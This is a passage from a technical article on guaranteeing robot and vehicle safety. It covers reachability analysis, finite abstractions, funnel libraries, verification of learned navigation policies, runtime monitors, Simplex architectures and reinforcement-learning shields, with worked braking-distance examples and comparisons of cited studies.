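$$1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 \text{ metres.}$$

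The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, during which a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.72 metres. Because the robot also moves while stopping, it has to detect the person from about 4.15 metres away to stop before they meet.

Whether a state is safe therefore depends on speeds and distances, which vary continuously, whereas the deletion procedure needs a finite list of states.

### States from which a collision is inevitable

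If a wall is 1.4 metres ahead of this vehicle and there is no room to swerve, the vehicle can't avoid hitting it. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. A single collision-free path is enough to rule this out. For a ground vehicle, that path usually ends in a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its path has to continue indefinitely, for example as a circle that stays clear of the terrain.

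If the obstacles stand still and the vehicle moves exactly as modelled, removing all inevitable collision states leaves the safe region.

If the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, a person who walks at 1.6 m/s and wants to touch it will eventually catch it in an open hall. If the model allows this, every state is an inevitable collision state and no policy is safe. Engineers can either limit what the person may do in the model or count contact as a collision only while the robot is moving. The figure of 4.15 metres assumes the second rule, so someone could still walk into a parked robot.

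### A game against the worst disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe region for continuous motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the computation as a game between two players. One chooses the robot's commands and tries to keep the robot out of the unsafe states. The other chooses the disturbance, such as wind or the steering of another vehicle, and tries to force the robot into them. The second player may take the current command into account. The gust that is worst for a drone's current command could occur by chance, even though wind doesn't respond to the drone's motors.

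The method starts from a function $g(x)$ that gives the distance from state $x$ to the boundary of the unsafe set, counted as negative inside the set. The *value* $V(x)$ is the smallest $g$ along the path from $x$ when both players act as well as they can. If $V(x)$ is positive, the robot can stay safe. The states where $V(x)$ is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*, which *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes as the states from which failure is inevitable even with the best control.

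A vehicle in front of a wall needs only two variables, the gap $r$ and the speed $v$. Leaving out the reaction time, full braking uses up $v^2/2$ metres, so

$$V(r,v) = r - \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

At 1.5 m/s, a 2-metre gap has a value of 0.875, and a 1-metre gap has a value of −0.125, which means a collision. If the floor may be slippery and braking can vary between 0.8 and 1 m/s², the disturbance player always picks 0.8. The smallest safe gap at 1.5 m/s then grows from 1.125 to about 1.41 metres.

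In most problems nobody can write the value down like this. A computer starts with $V = g$ and works backwards in time by solving

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\; \max_u \min_d \, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0,$$

where $f(x,u,d)$ is the rate at which the state changes under command $u$ and disturbance $d$. The inner part is the rate at which the value changes when the robot picks its best command against the worst disturbance. The minimum with 0 ensures that values only ever fall as the calculation goes further back, because a collision still counts if the robot comes out on the other side of the obstacle. The calculation resembles the deletion procedure, except that it lowers a number at each state until the state drops out.

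In the wall example without the slippery floor, the gap changes at rate $-v$ and the speed at rate $u$, which lies between −1 and 1. The gradient of $V$ is $(1, -v)$, so the inner part is $-v - vu$. Its maximum is 0, reached at full braking ($u = -1$), so the value no longer falls. This confirms that $r - v^2/2$ is the final answer.

The calculation also supplies a policy, which is to use the command that attains the maximum. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) says this controller steers the system towards states with higher values. Weekly and Bayen (2026) explain in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that the robot needs it only at the edge of the tube. Farther outside the tube, the robot has a choice of commands. Inside the tube, the controller is still worth using because the actual disturbance may be milder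 than the worst case.

A tube computed for a limited time can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s, 1.05 metres from a wall, travels 1 metre in its first second of full braking and hits the wall shortly afterwards. A calculation covering only that second would classify the starting state as safe. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) therefore uses the value function only after it has stopped changing, when it covers unlimited time.

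### Why the grid becomes too large

The usual programs store the value on a grid, and each added variable multiplies the number of cells. With 51 cells per variable, three variables need 132,651 cells, four need 6.8 million, and six need 17.6 billion. At 4 bytes per cell, the six-variable grid takes 70 gigabytes. A common model of a drone has twelve variables and would need about $3 \times 10^{20}$ cells.

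Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles the three-variable grid in 9 milliseconds and the four-variable grid in 222 milliseconds. Previous applications typically took minutes to hours per case. They argue that a robot should recompute its tube continually, because a tube computed before the mission no longer protects it once the wind or the obstacles change. For small models, a solver this fast weakens one of the main reasons for precomputing anything. They acknowledge that computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and recommend other methods above four.

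Their tests also show how much a computed tube depends on numerical settings. On a pursuit problem with four variables, their tube was at first more than 7% smaller than the one from an established program, so it classified more states as safe. The two programs used different smoothing and different assumptions at the edge of the grid. When both settings were matched, the results agreed to within 0.6%. Such programs approach the true tube as the grid gets finer, but on any given grid the computed tube may be slightly too small, so engineers who rely on it need to add a margin.

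One way to extend the method is to split a model into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately, as Bansal and colleagues report doing for drone models with six and ten variables. Another is to approximate the value function with a neural network instead of a grid, but the result guarantees nothing until someone bounds the network's errors.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) uses two precomputed tubes for an indoor robot, one for collisions with the fixed obstacles on the map and one for collisions with a moving person. While the robot drives, its planner discards every state in either tube. The experiments include real runs among people. Keeping the tubes separate makes both small enough to compute, but in general two tubes can miss a combined danger. If a person approaches from the left and there is a wall on the right, the robot may be able to avoid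 either one but not both.

### Turning continuous motion into a finite table

Engineers can also go back to a finite table, provided that it includes every outcome that could occur, even if it also includes some that could not. They divide positions and speeds into cells and treat each cell as one state. For every cell and command, they compute a box that contains every position and speed the robot could have at the next time step, from any starting point in the cell and under any permitted disturbance. They count every cell that the box touches as a possible outcome of the command. The result is a *finite abstraction*, and the deletion procedure works on it as before.

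Suppose each cell in the table covers 10 cm of position and 0.1 m/s of speed. A vehicle starts between 2.0 and 2.1 metres along an aisle, travelling at 1.0 to 1.1 m/s, and brakes at 1 ± 0.05 m/s² for 0.2 seconds. It ends up between 2.179 and 2.301 metres along the aisle, at a speed between 0.79 and 0.91 m/s. These ranges overlap three position cells and three speed cells, so this single braking command has nine possible outcomes in the table.

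Most of those nine outcomes come from the coarseness of the cells rather than from the brakes. The planner must account for all of them, so it may reject a route that the real robot could drive safely. The abstraction may even have no safe policy when the real system has one. Finer cells reduce this problem but make the table larger.

Narendra and colleagues built such a table for their robot arm. Computing it took 290 seconds per scene, with 75 spent listing the outcomes and 215 finding the policy. A lookup then takes about 0.05 milliseconds. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in every trial without violating the safety limits. A standard planner, with a separate controller following its path, succeeded in 76% of trials and violated the limits in 10%.

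Their arm has seven joints, and a table of all joint angles and speeds would be far too large. They therefore put only the position and velocity of the hand in the table, and a second controller turns each acceleration from the table into joint torques. Most of the assumptions that tie the table to the real arm came up in the first section. A wheeled vehicle with a similar table would need much the same ones:

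| Assumption for the arm | What could break it on a wheeled vehicle |
|---|---|
| the listed outcomes include every next state that the model allows | a programming error in the calculation of the boxes |
| a cell counts as safe, or as the goal, only if all of it is | a cell that extends slightly beyond the edge of a loading ramp |
| the actual acceleration stays within the disturbance bound of the commanded one | worn brakes, a wet floor or a heavy load |
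| the map of obstacles matches the room | a pallet that someone has left in the aisle |
| the safety margin covers the hand and its tool | a load that sticks out over the side |

Only the first two are mathematical and can be checked at a desk. The third links the table to the physical controller, and on a vehicle it can stop being true as the brakes wear.

The guarantee covers only the hand, so the elbow may still hit something. Narendra and colleagues define safety only at the sampling times and rely on the margin around obstacles to cover the motion in between. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s with a 0.2-second time step travels 30 cm between samples, so in the model it could pass through a thin post without any sample falling inside the post.

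When an obstacle moves, the list of outcomes remains valid because it depends on the arm, not the room. A second version of the system therefore keeps the list and recomputes only the policy, which took 155 milliseconds on average in simulation. On the real arm, this version completed 27 of 30 trials, some with moving obstacles, and stopped without a collision in the other three.

### Libraries of manoeuvres

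Drones and fast vehicles often have too many variables for any grid. Engineers can instead prepare a limited number of manoeuvres, such as "fly straight" or "bank left", and compute how far the robot can stray from the planned path during each one. The result is a *funnel*, a region around the path in which a robot that starts inside stays inside until the manoeuvre ends. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, calls its two ends the *inlet* and the *outlet*. If the outlet of one funnel fits into the inlet of the next, the robot can perform the two manoeuvres in sequence and the guarantee covers both.

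To prove that nothing leaves a funnel, engineers need to look only at its boundary. Let $L(x,t)$ measure how far the robot is from the planned path at time $t$, and let $\rho(t)$ be the largest value of $L$ inside the funnel. The condition is

$$L = \rho \;\Rightarrow\; \dot L \le \dot\rho,$$

or in words, a robot on the boundary must not drift outwards faster than the funnel widens.

The boundary contains infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them one by one. If all the functions are polynomials, it can instead look for a polynomial $\lambda$ that makes

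$$\dot\rho - \dot L - \lambda\,(\rho - L)$$

a sum of squares. Squares are never negative, so the expression isn't either. On the boundary $\rho - L$ is zero, the last term vanishes, and what remains is the condition above. This search is much easier than checking directly whether a polynomial is ever negative, but it can fail even when the funnel is sound, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

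Few robots have polynomial equations of motion. Even a simple wheeled vehicle's model contains the sine and cosine of its heading. Jaffar replaces these with polynomial approximations, so the certificate applies to the approximate model. A test with the original equations at 39,000 points on the boundary of each funnel found no violations. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the approximation does little harm. Jaffar's equations also omit outside disturbances, so the funnels cover a robot that starts slightly off its path but not one pushed by a gust along the way.

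*Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2016) accounts for bounded disturbances. Its library is only partly a precomputed policy, because the manoeuvres and funnels are ready before take-off but the planner can choose among them only once the robot sees the obstacles. The planner then looks for a funnel that fits between the obstacles. It can shift a funnel to the robot's current position because an aeroplane's dynamics do not depend on where it is.

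Accounting for funnels can change which manoeuvre looks safer. Majumdar and Tedrake describe a drone in a forest that can either roll sharply and miss the trees by a wide margin, or fly straight and pass close to them. The roll would be safer without wind, but wind disturbs a rolling aircraft much more, so its funnel is wider and may touch a tree where the narrow funnel of the straight flight does not.

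The library was tested on a small fixed-wing aeroplane that flew at about 12 mph (5.4 m/s) among obstacles in a room where motion-capture cameras tracked it. A drone that has to find trees with its own sensors would have a harder task.

*Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) describes a library for a small Crazyflie drone. A computer checked every transition between regions in the library using exact arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. The proof uses a simple model with bounded wind. In 21 simulated flights with a more detailed model, the drone stayed inside its tube at every sample. Changing the task's time window requires only a short recalculation, but engineers have to verify the library again if the drone's model, the wind limits, the obstacles or the manoeuvres change.

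### Places the robot has not seen

A funnel or a table can only keep a robot clear of mapped obstacles. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) studies robots that discover obstacles as they move. It defines a policy as safe if its actions cannot cause a collision in any environment consistent with what the robot has seen so far. Any unseen space could be occupied, so the robot must never enter a state from which a collision with something unseen could become unavoidable.

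In one example, a robot's stopping distance at top speed is greater than its sensing range. In an empty hall, the fastest way to the goal is to accelerate to top speed and hold that speed. The robot would arrive unharmed, but the policy is unsafe because the robot could not have stopped in time if there had been an obstacle.

For the vehicle at the start of this section, the rule sets a speed limit that depends on how far it can see. If it can see only 1 metre ahead at a corner, it may drive at no more than about 1.23 m/s, because at that speed its reaction and braking distances add up to 1 metre.

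Computing all inevitable collision states would take too long, so Janson and colleagues check just three manoeuvres: braking straight ahead, braking while turning left, and braking while turning right. They accept a state if at least one of these stops the robot within the space already seen. This check may reject a state from which another manoeuvre would avoid a collision, but it never accepts an inevitable collision state.

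The robot may still guess what lies ahead, for instance from an old map or a machine-learning model, and plan its route accordingly. The safety check does not use this guess, so the robot loses only time if the guess is wrong.

In simulated mazes, the vehicle took wide turns at corners without being programmed to, because this let it see round them earlier and brake less. On 500 random hallway maps, it travelled faster than a vehicle using a learning-based method that allows some risk of collision. To match its travel times, that method would have had to allow a collision probability of about 5%. Each decision took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to compute, so a real robot would have to compute its next move while carrying out the current one.

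The guarantee assumes perfect sensors, exact control and obstacles that never move. If someone might step out from behind the corner at 1.6 m/s, the speed limit with 1 metre of view falls from 1.23 to about 0.34 m/s. A warehouse robot held to this standard would have to pass every shelf end very slowly, so the operator may prefer mirrors, barriers or separate lanes.

In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid heavy precomputation by calculating, as the vehicle drives, a set that contains every state it might reach. The method reduced safety violations by over 99% in a racing simulation, and a model car using it completed its runs without crashing.

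### Checking a learned policy after training

A navigation policy learned by a neural network is also fixed before the robot starts work, but it is not computed from a safety rule. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore train such a policy first and check its safety afterwards.

The policy receives 20 distance readings from a laser scanner, the direction and distance of the goal, and the previous command, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. It learns by trial and error in a simulated 10-metre-square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each time step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds a penalty point. The method of He and colleagues limits the average number of points over the worst 10% of runs. Many other methods limit the average over all runs, which lets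 good runs compensate for a few terrible ones.

After training, a safety check is run on each state from the recorded runs. A tool called POLAR calculates guaranteed limits on both speeds the policy might command, given any sensor error up to a fixed bound. Nine commands from within these limits are then each simulated for one time step and checked for collisions. The *safety rate* is the share of states that pass. The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state, and it works only because the network is very small.

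They also ran the policy on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in 500 trials. The robot reached the goal in 98.3% of simulated runs and 90.0% of real ones. The table compares the policy with two of the six other methods they tested.

| Policy | Collisions | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, simulation | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| He and colleagues, real robot | 8.0% | 99.2% |
| TD3, no safety limit, simulation | 15.0% | 98.4% |
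| RCPO, limit on average penalty, simulation | 4.0% | 97.4% |

He and colleagues conclude that the safety rate reveals risks that average penalties miss, because RCPO had fewer penalty points than their own policy but a lower safety rate. The table also suggests that the safety rate can miss differences in collision risk. TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. On the real robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, about 40 crashes in 500 trials, while the safety rate stayed the same. Even in the simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed.

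The likely reason is that the check covers only the next step. The vehicle from the start of this section, travelling at 1.5 m/s and 1 metre from a wall, would pass the check because it moves 30 cm in the next 0.2 seconds without touching anything. But it needs 1.125 metres to brake, so it is already in an inevitable collision state. A single pass of the deletion procedure has the same limitation.

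He and colleagues state that their check is not a proof of safety for the robot and policy together. Only the limits on the two speeds are proven. The check uses a sample of nine commands from within those limits, and its states come only from particular runs. The simulated motion also has no delay between command and movement, although He and colleagues give such delays as one reason for the weaker results on the real robot. A proof would have to follow the policy over many steps from every possible starting state and show that the robot never enters an inevitable collision state.

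## How do runtime monitors and shields differ from a policy fixed in advance?

He and colleagues checked their learned navigation policy after training, but they could not prove it safe. Engineers who want to use an unproven controller can add a component that checks it while the robot runs. A runtime monitor only reports a problem, a Simplex architecture takes control away from the controller, and a shield blocks individual actions.

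### A monitor that raises an alarm

Suppose a vehicle must stand still for two time steps after a person has come within a metre of it. With *near* for "a person is within a metre" and *move* for "the vehicle is moving", the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) is

$$G(\mathit{near} \rightarrow (X\,\neg\mathit{move} \land X X\,\neg\mathit{move})).$$

A monitor for this rule doesn't have to store everything that has happened. It needs only a counter for the number of steps the vehicle still has to stand still. At each step, it reads the two values and does the following:

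1. If the counter is above 0 and the vehicle is moving, it raises the alarm.
2. Otherwise, if a person is near, it sets the counter to 2.
3. If nobody is near, it lowers the counter by 1, unless the counter is already 0.

| Step | Person near | Vehicle moving | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 2 |
| 3 | no | no | 1 |
| 4 | no | yes | alarm |

The counter and the alarm form a *safety automaton*, a finite set of states that includes an error state. Known algorithms can translate any safety property written in LTL into such an automaton (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017).

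No monitor can detect a violation of "the vehicle eventually delivers its load", because the vehicle could always still deliver it later. Engineers therefore have to add a deadline. "The vehicle delivers its load within 30 minutes" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as 30 minutes have passed without a delivery.

In the table, the alarm comes when the vehicle is already moving, which would be too late to prevent a collision. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. A useful monitor therefore checks for an earlier warning sign, such as the robot approaching the edge of its safe region, and another component has to act on the alarm.

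### Simplex: switching to a verified controller

A Simplex architecture contains two complete controllers and a switch. The unverified controller pursues the task and may be a neural network. The verified controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the robot safe from a certain set of states. In each control cycle, the switch

1. calculates every state the robot could be in at the end of the cycle, whatever the unverified controller commands,
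2. leaves the unverified controller in charge if the verified controller could keep the robot safe from all of these states,
3. and otherwise hands over to the verified controller.

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and has a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. At full braking it stops in 0.5 metres. But if the unverified controller accelerates for one more cycle, the vehicle covers 0.105 metres, reaches 1.1 m/s and then needs 0.605 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to trigger braking when the wall is still 0.71 metres away.

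The switch and the verified controller need a proof, but the unverified controller doesn't, because the calculation already allows for its worst command. Engineers also have to decide when the unverified controller may take over again. Without an extra margin, the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

The main drawback is that the switch takes away all control at once, so the vehicle brakes even when a small steering correction would have been enough.

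### A shield computed from the safe region

A shield intervenes in single actions. It uses the safe region $W$, which the deletion procedure computes, and in each state $s$ it permits the actions

$$\mathrm{Permitted}(s) = \{\, a : \mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

A safe policy can come from the same calculation, but it stores only one of these actions. The shield stores all of them and lets the nominal controller, the component that carries out the task, choose among them. The proof is the same for both, because every permitted action keeps the robot in $W$.

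Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the controller did afterwards.

Their running example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that lets in up to 2 litres per second. Once the valve is opened or closed, it has to stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 6 more litres may flow in before the valve can close again. A monitor that only checked for an overflow would raise its alarm too late to prevent one.

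Engineers can place the shield before or after the nominal controller. A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* replaces the controller's chosen action if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished controller that cannot take such a list. If the controller ranks its actions, the post-shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. A controller trained with a post-shield may still propose unsafe actions after training, because the shield has always corrected them. The shield must then stay in place as long as the robot is in use.

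### Equally safe, but not equally useful

Vermaelen and Holvoet computed a policy for their factory vehicle, not a shield, but their model contains everything needed for one. If the vehicle may also wait, three of the states look like this:

| State | The policy's action | Actions a shield would permit |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, battery ok, no load, belt off | drive to workstation 1 | drive to either workstation or the charger, or wait |
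| corridor, battery low, no load, belt off | drive to the charger | drive to either workstation or the charger, or wait |
| workstation 2, battery ok, no load, belt on | stop the belt | stop the belt, or wait |

Suppose that no workpiece will arrive at workstation 1 for the next 20 minutes. The policy sends the vehicle there anyway, because the model has no variable for waiting workpieces. The vehicle stands idle, and later has to spend 20 minutes charging while workpieces pile up. A nominal controller that knows the production schedule would charge the vehicle during the quiet period, which gains five deliveries if each takes 4 minutes. In both cases, the vehicle never runs its belt in the corridor.

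A bad nominal controller could drive the vehicle back and forth between the corridor and workstation 1 all day, and the shield would permit every move. The shield would also let the vehicle ignore a low battery, because none of the safety rules covers the battery. The engineers give up Tumato's guarantee that the goods eventually arrive when they replace the policy with a shield.

They could instead add a "workpiece waiting" variable to the model and compute a better policy, which would double the number of states from 32 to 64. A shield's model can leave out everything that matters only to the task, as Carr and colleagues did in the safety part of their drone example.

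### Experiments with shields

Researchers first developed shields for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs, and later applied them to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. Such a program tries out actions at random and therefore makes many dangerous mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested a shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a warehouse floor plan in which units carry packages through corridors and must avoid each other. The shield looked 10 steps ahead, and the paper compared the learners' scores during training with and without it.

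In one of two newer experiments reported by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a second drone might try to collide with a simulated delivery drone. The unshielded learner eventually avoided collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded learner never had a collision and needed only a fraction of the training time.

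In the other experiment, wind could push the drone into a building. Könighofer and colleagues limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With a limit of 0%, the drone flew all the way round the building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it took a route between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, learned faster, and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of 0%.

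In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe a software library that lets developers add a shield to common learning programs. In one test, a robot crossed slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal fairly well but fell into the lava throughout training. With a shield set to limits of 1% and 0.1%, it fell in only rarely. In another test, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, and the unshielded robot never learned to avoid it reliably.

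These results are stronger evidence about learning than about safety on a factory floor. The library generates the shield's model from the simulated world, so the two always match. The tests therefore can't show what happens when the model is wrong, which is the main concern with a real robot. The library also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small models.

When positions and speeds are continuous, a shield may have no safe action in some states. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to verify in advance that this can't happen, even for shields with memory, such as one that stops a robot from driving in loops. In a navigation test, the shield kept the robot safe without lowering its success rate.

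### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A vehicle that brakes hard to avoid a wall may throw its load onto the floor. To prevent this, a shield needs to limit acceleration as well as position. Engineers usually have to add speed and acceleration to the model by hand. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, calculate them from the robot's recent positions instead.

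If $s_t$ is the position at time $t$ and each step lasts one second, the speed is $s_t - s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is

$$s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}.$$

Suppose a vehicle was at 10 metres and is now at 14. If an action could take it to 20 metres, the acceleration would be $20 - 28 + 10 = 2$ m/s², so a shield with a limit of 1 m/s² blocks the action. The shield needs to store only two positions, because the possible next position supplies the third. A limit on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, requires three stored positions. In general, a limit on the $k$-th derivative of position requires $k$ stored positions, and Cano and colleagues prove that fewer are not always enough.

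The number of possible position sequences grows quickly, so their fastest method for large models works in stages. It first removes positions from which the vehicle can't avoid the wall, then sequences that are too fast, and only then checks acceleration and jerk. On a grid of 470 by 120 cells, this took 19 seconds, compared with 48 for checking everything at once, because about 90% of the candidates had already dropped out. On a slightly larger grid with looser limits, no candidates dropped out early, and neither method finished within a minute. All the tests were simulations.

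Each added limit makes the safe region smaller. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.125 metres to stop if it may brake at 1 m/s², but 2.25 metres if it may brake at only 0.5 m/s². If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead of the vehicle with the lower limit, no action satisfies both the collision rule and the braking limit. Engineers have to decide in advance which of the two the vehicle should violate, and for a vehicle carrying boxes that should be the braking limit.

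### Shields that allow some risk

If every useful action carries a small risk, a shield that demands certainty blocks them all. A *probabilistic shield* calculates the risk of each action, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$, often within a limited number of steps. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If every action's risk exceeds $\delta$, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky ones.

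The threshold applies to each decision, so it may not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to a vehicle with four blind corners on its route. At each corner, the vehicle can slow down, which is safe, or drive fast, with a 10% risk of a collision. The threshold is also 10%. The shield calculates the risk at each corner as if the vehicle will slow down at every later corner, so it permits driving fast. A vehicle that drives fast at all four has a collision risk of $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$.

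The shield could track a risk budget, as Axelrod and colleagues do, and forbid fast driving once the vehicle has used up its 10%. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no probabilistic shield can both always keep the total risk within a limit and never interfere with a controller that is already safe enough.

Their proof uses a five-state model, but the idea can be illustrated with a vehicle. Suppose traffic sends the vehicle into aisle 1 or aisle 2 with equal probability, driving fast in either aisle carries a 1% risk, and the limit is 0.5% per trip. A controller that drives fast only in aisle 1 meets the limit, with a total risk of 0.5%, and so does one that drives fast only in aisle 2. A shield that leaves both controllers alone has to permit driving fast in each aisle. But then it also permits a controller that drives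 fast in both, which has a total risk of 1%. When the vehicle is in aisle 1, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in aisle 2.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always respect the limit but block some acceptable controllers. Each shield at first allows only the safest actions. The researchers then add others from recorded runs, as long as the worst controller the shield would permit stays within the limit. The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignored safety. The limit on the crash probability was 20%.

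| Shield | Crash probability | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| threshold for each decision | 24.0% | practically all |
| built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

With the threshold shield, the drone exceeded the 20% limit on crash risk and crashed as often as with no shield. With the shield built from recorded runs, the crash rate was almost exactly at the limit. Nobody would accept a 20% crash risk for a real drone, but with a limit of 1%, this shield permitted only 21.8% of the actions, barely more than the classical shield. At least in this test, its advantage was therefore largest when the limit was too loose for practical use.

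A shield can also improve with data from more runs. Heck and colleagues show that it can safely be updated between runs, but not during one. If it changes during a run, the total risk can exceed the limit even though every version would be safe by itself.

Other recent methods also aim for a strict guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) achieves one by adding information to the state, provided that engineers know the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models with uncertain probabilities. It requires every permitted choice to leave the robot with another permitted choice under all the probabilities considered possible. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates the safe region from data. It uses some runs to enlarge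 the region and separate runs to certify it, to avoid testing the region on the data that produced it.

### The approaches compared

| | Fixed policy | Monitor | Simplex | Shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must model | actions, outcomes, unsafe states and the task | the condition to check | the robot's motion and the unsafe states | actions, outcomes and unsafe states | the same, with probabilities |
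| Computed beforehand | one action per state | the automaton | the verified controller and its safe states | all safe actions per state | the risk of each action |
| Computed during operation | the current state | the current state and one step of the automaton | the current state, a short prediction and the task controller's command | the current state and the task controller's choice | the same as for a shield |
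| Guarantee | safety, and often progress under fairness | a report of each violation | safety | safety | limited risk per decision, and in some designs per run |
| Outside the model | no warning, and the action may be wrong | an alarm, if the condition covers the event | the verified controller may fail too | permitted actions may be unsafe | the actual risk may exceed the limit |
| Effect on the task | fixed by the model | none until an alarm | interruptions near the edge of the safe states | depends on the task controller | fewer blocked actions than with a shield |
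| What an assessor must examine | the model, the table and the sensors | the condition, the sensors and the response to an alarm | the switch, the verified controller and the sensors | the model, the permitted actions, the fallback and the sensors | also the probabilities and how risks add up |

### One fixed action or a choice?

Vermaelen and Holvoet argue for fixing everything in advance because replanning with limited computing power can introduce risk and delay, whereas a precomputed policy makes the robot's behaviour stable and predictable. This is a good argument against replanning, but it applies less to shields. A simple shield is also a table that engineers compute in advance, and looking up a list of actions takes hardly longer than looking up a single action. Even the slowest shield that Heck and colleagues tested made about 700 decisions per second.

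The argument about predictability is stronger. An engineer can read all 32 entries of the factory policy and may notice a danger that nobody wrote down as a rule. A shield with three permitted actions in each of the 24 safe states allows $3^{24}$ different policies, or about 282 billion. All of them obey the rules, but there are too many for anyone to check for a forgotten hazard. If an action that the engineers should have forbidden earns more reward, a learned controller may find it.

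Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that shields are often hard for people to interpret. They compute decision trees that explain why a shield permits some actions and blocks others, and report that these trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. The trees help an assessor understand the existing rules, but don't show whether a rule is missing.

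The case for runtime protection is that many useful controllers will never fit into a table. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey robots whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Engineers can't list all possible images, but they may be able to list the robot's speeds and its distances from obstacles. A shield can then restrict the network without anyone having to understand how the network works.

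The shield still needs those speeds and distances from a source engineers trust. If it relies on the network to detect a person ahead, it fails whenever the network does. Könighofer and colleagues say that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

A monitor that compares what actually happens with what engineers expected can respond to the difference, and supporters of runtime protection can argue that this is an advantage. The argument does not extend to a shield, which looks up the current state just as a policy does and can be worse than a policy when the model is wrong. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something that the model rules out, the shield permits every action from then on. This is mathematically reasonable because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, but in a warehouse the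 same event should at least trigger an alarm.

For the factory vehicle, a fixed policy seems the better choice. The task is simple, people can review the whole table, and an occasional idle period does little harm. A shield makes more sense where the task changes every day or depends on much more information than safety does. Engineers can also combine the two by using a precomputed policy as the shield's fallback, so that whenever the shield rejects an action, the robot takes one that someone has reviewed.

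### Does a correct-by-construction policy need runtime verification?

Vermaelen and Holvoet write that their method eliminates "the need for (runtime) verification". If the planner and the model are correct, a monitor that checks the belt rule during operation would never raise an alarm, but nobody can prove in advance that the model is correct.

In the factory model, the stop command always stops the belt. Suppose the relay that switches the belt motor sticks while the vehicle is at workstation 2. The software reports that the belt is still running, so the policy keeps sending the stop command. The vehicle stays where it is, which is safe, but nobody learns that it has a fault. If someone then pushes the vehicle into the corridor to clear the workstation, the belt runs among people, and the policy still only repeats the stop command.

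A monitor could detect this fault with a formula that Vermaelen and Holvoet themselves provide. They describe the possible results of action $a$ in state $s$ as

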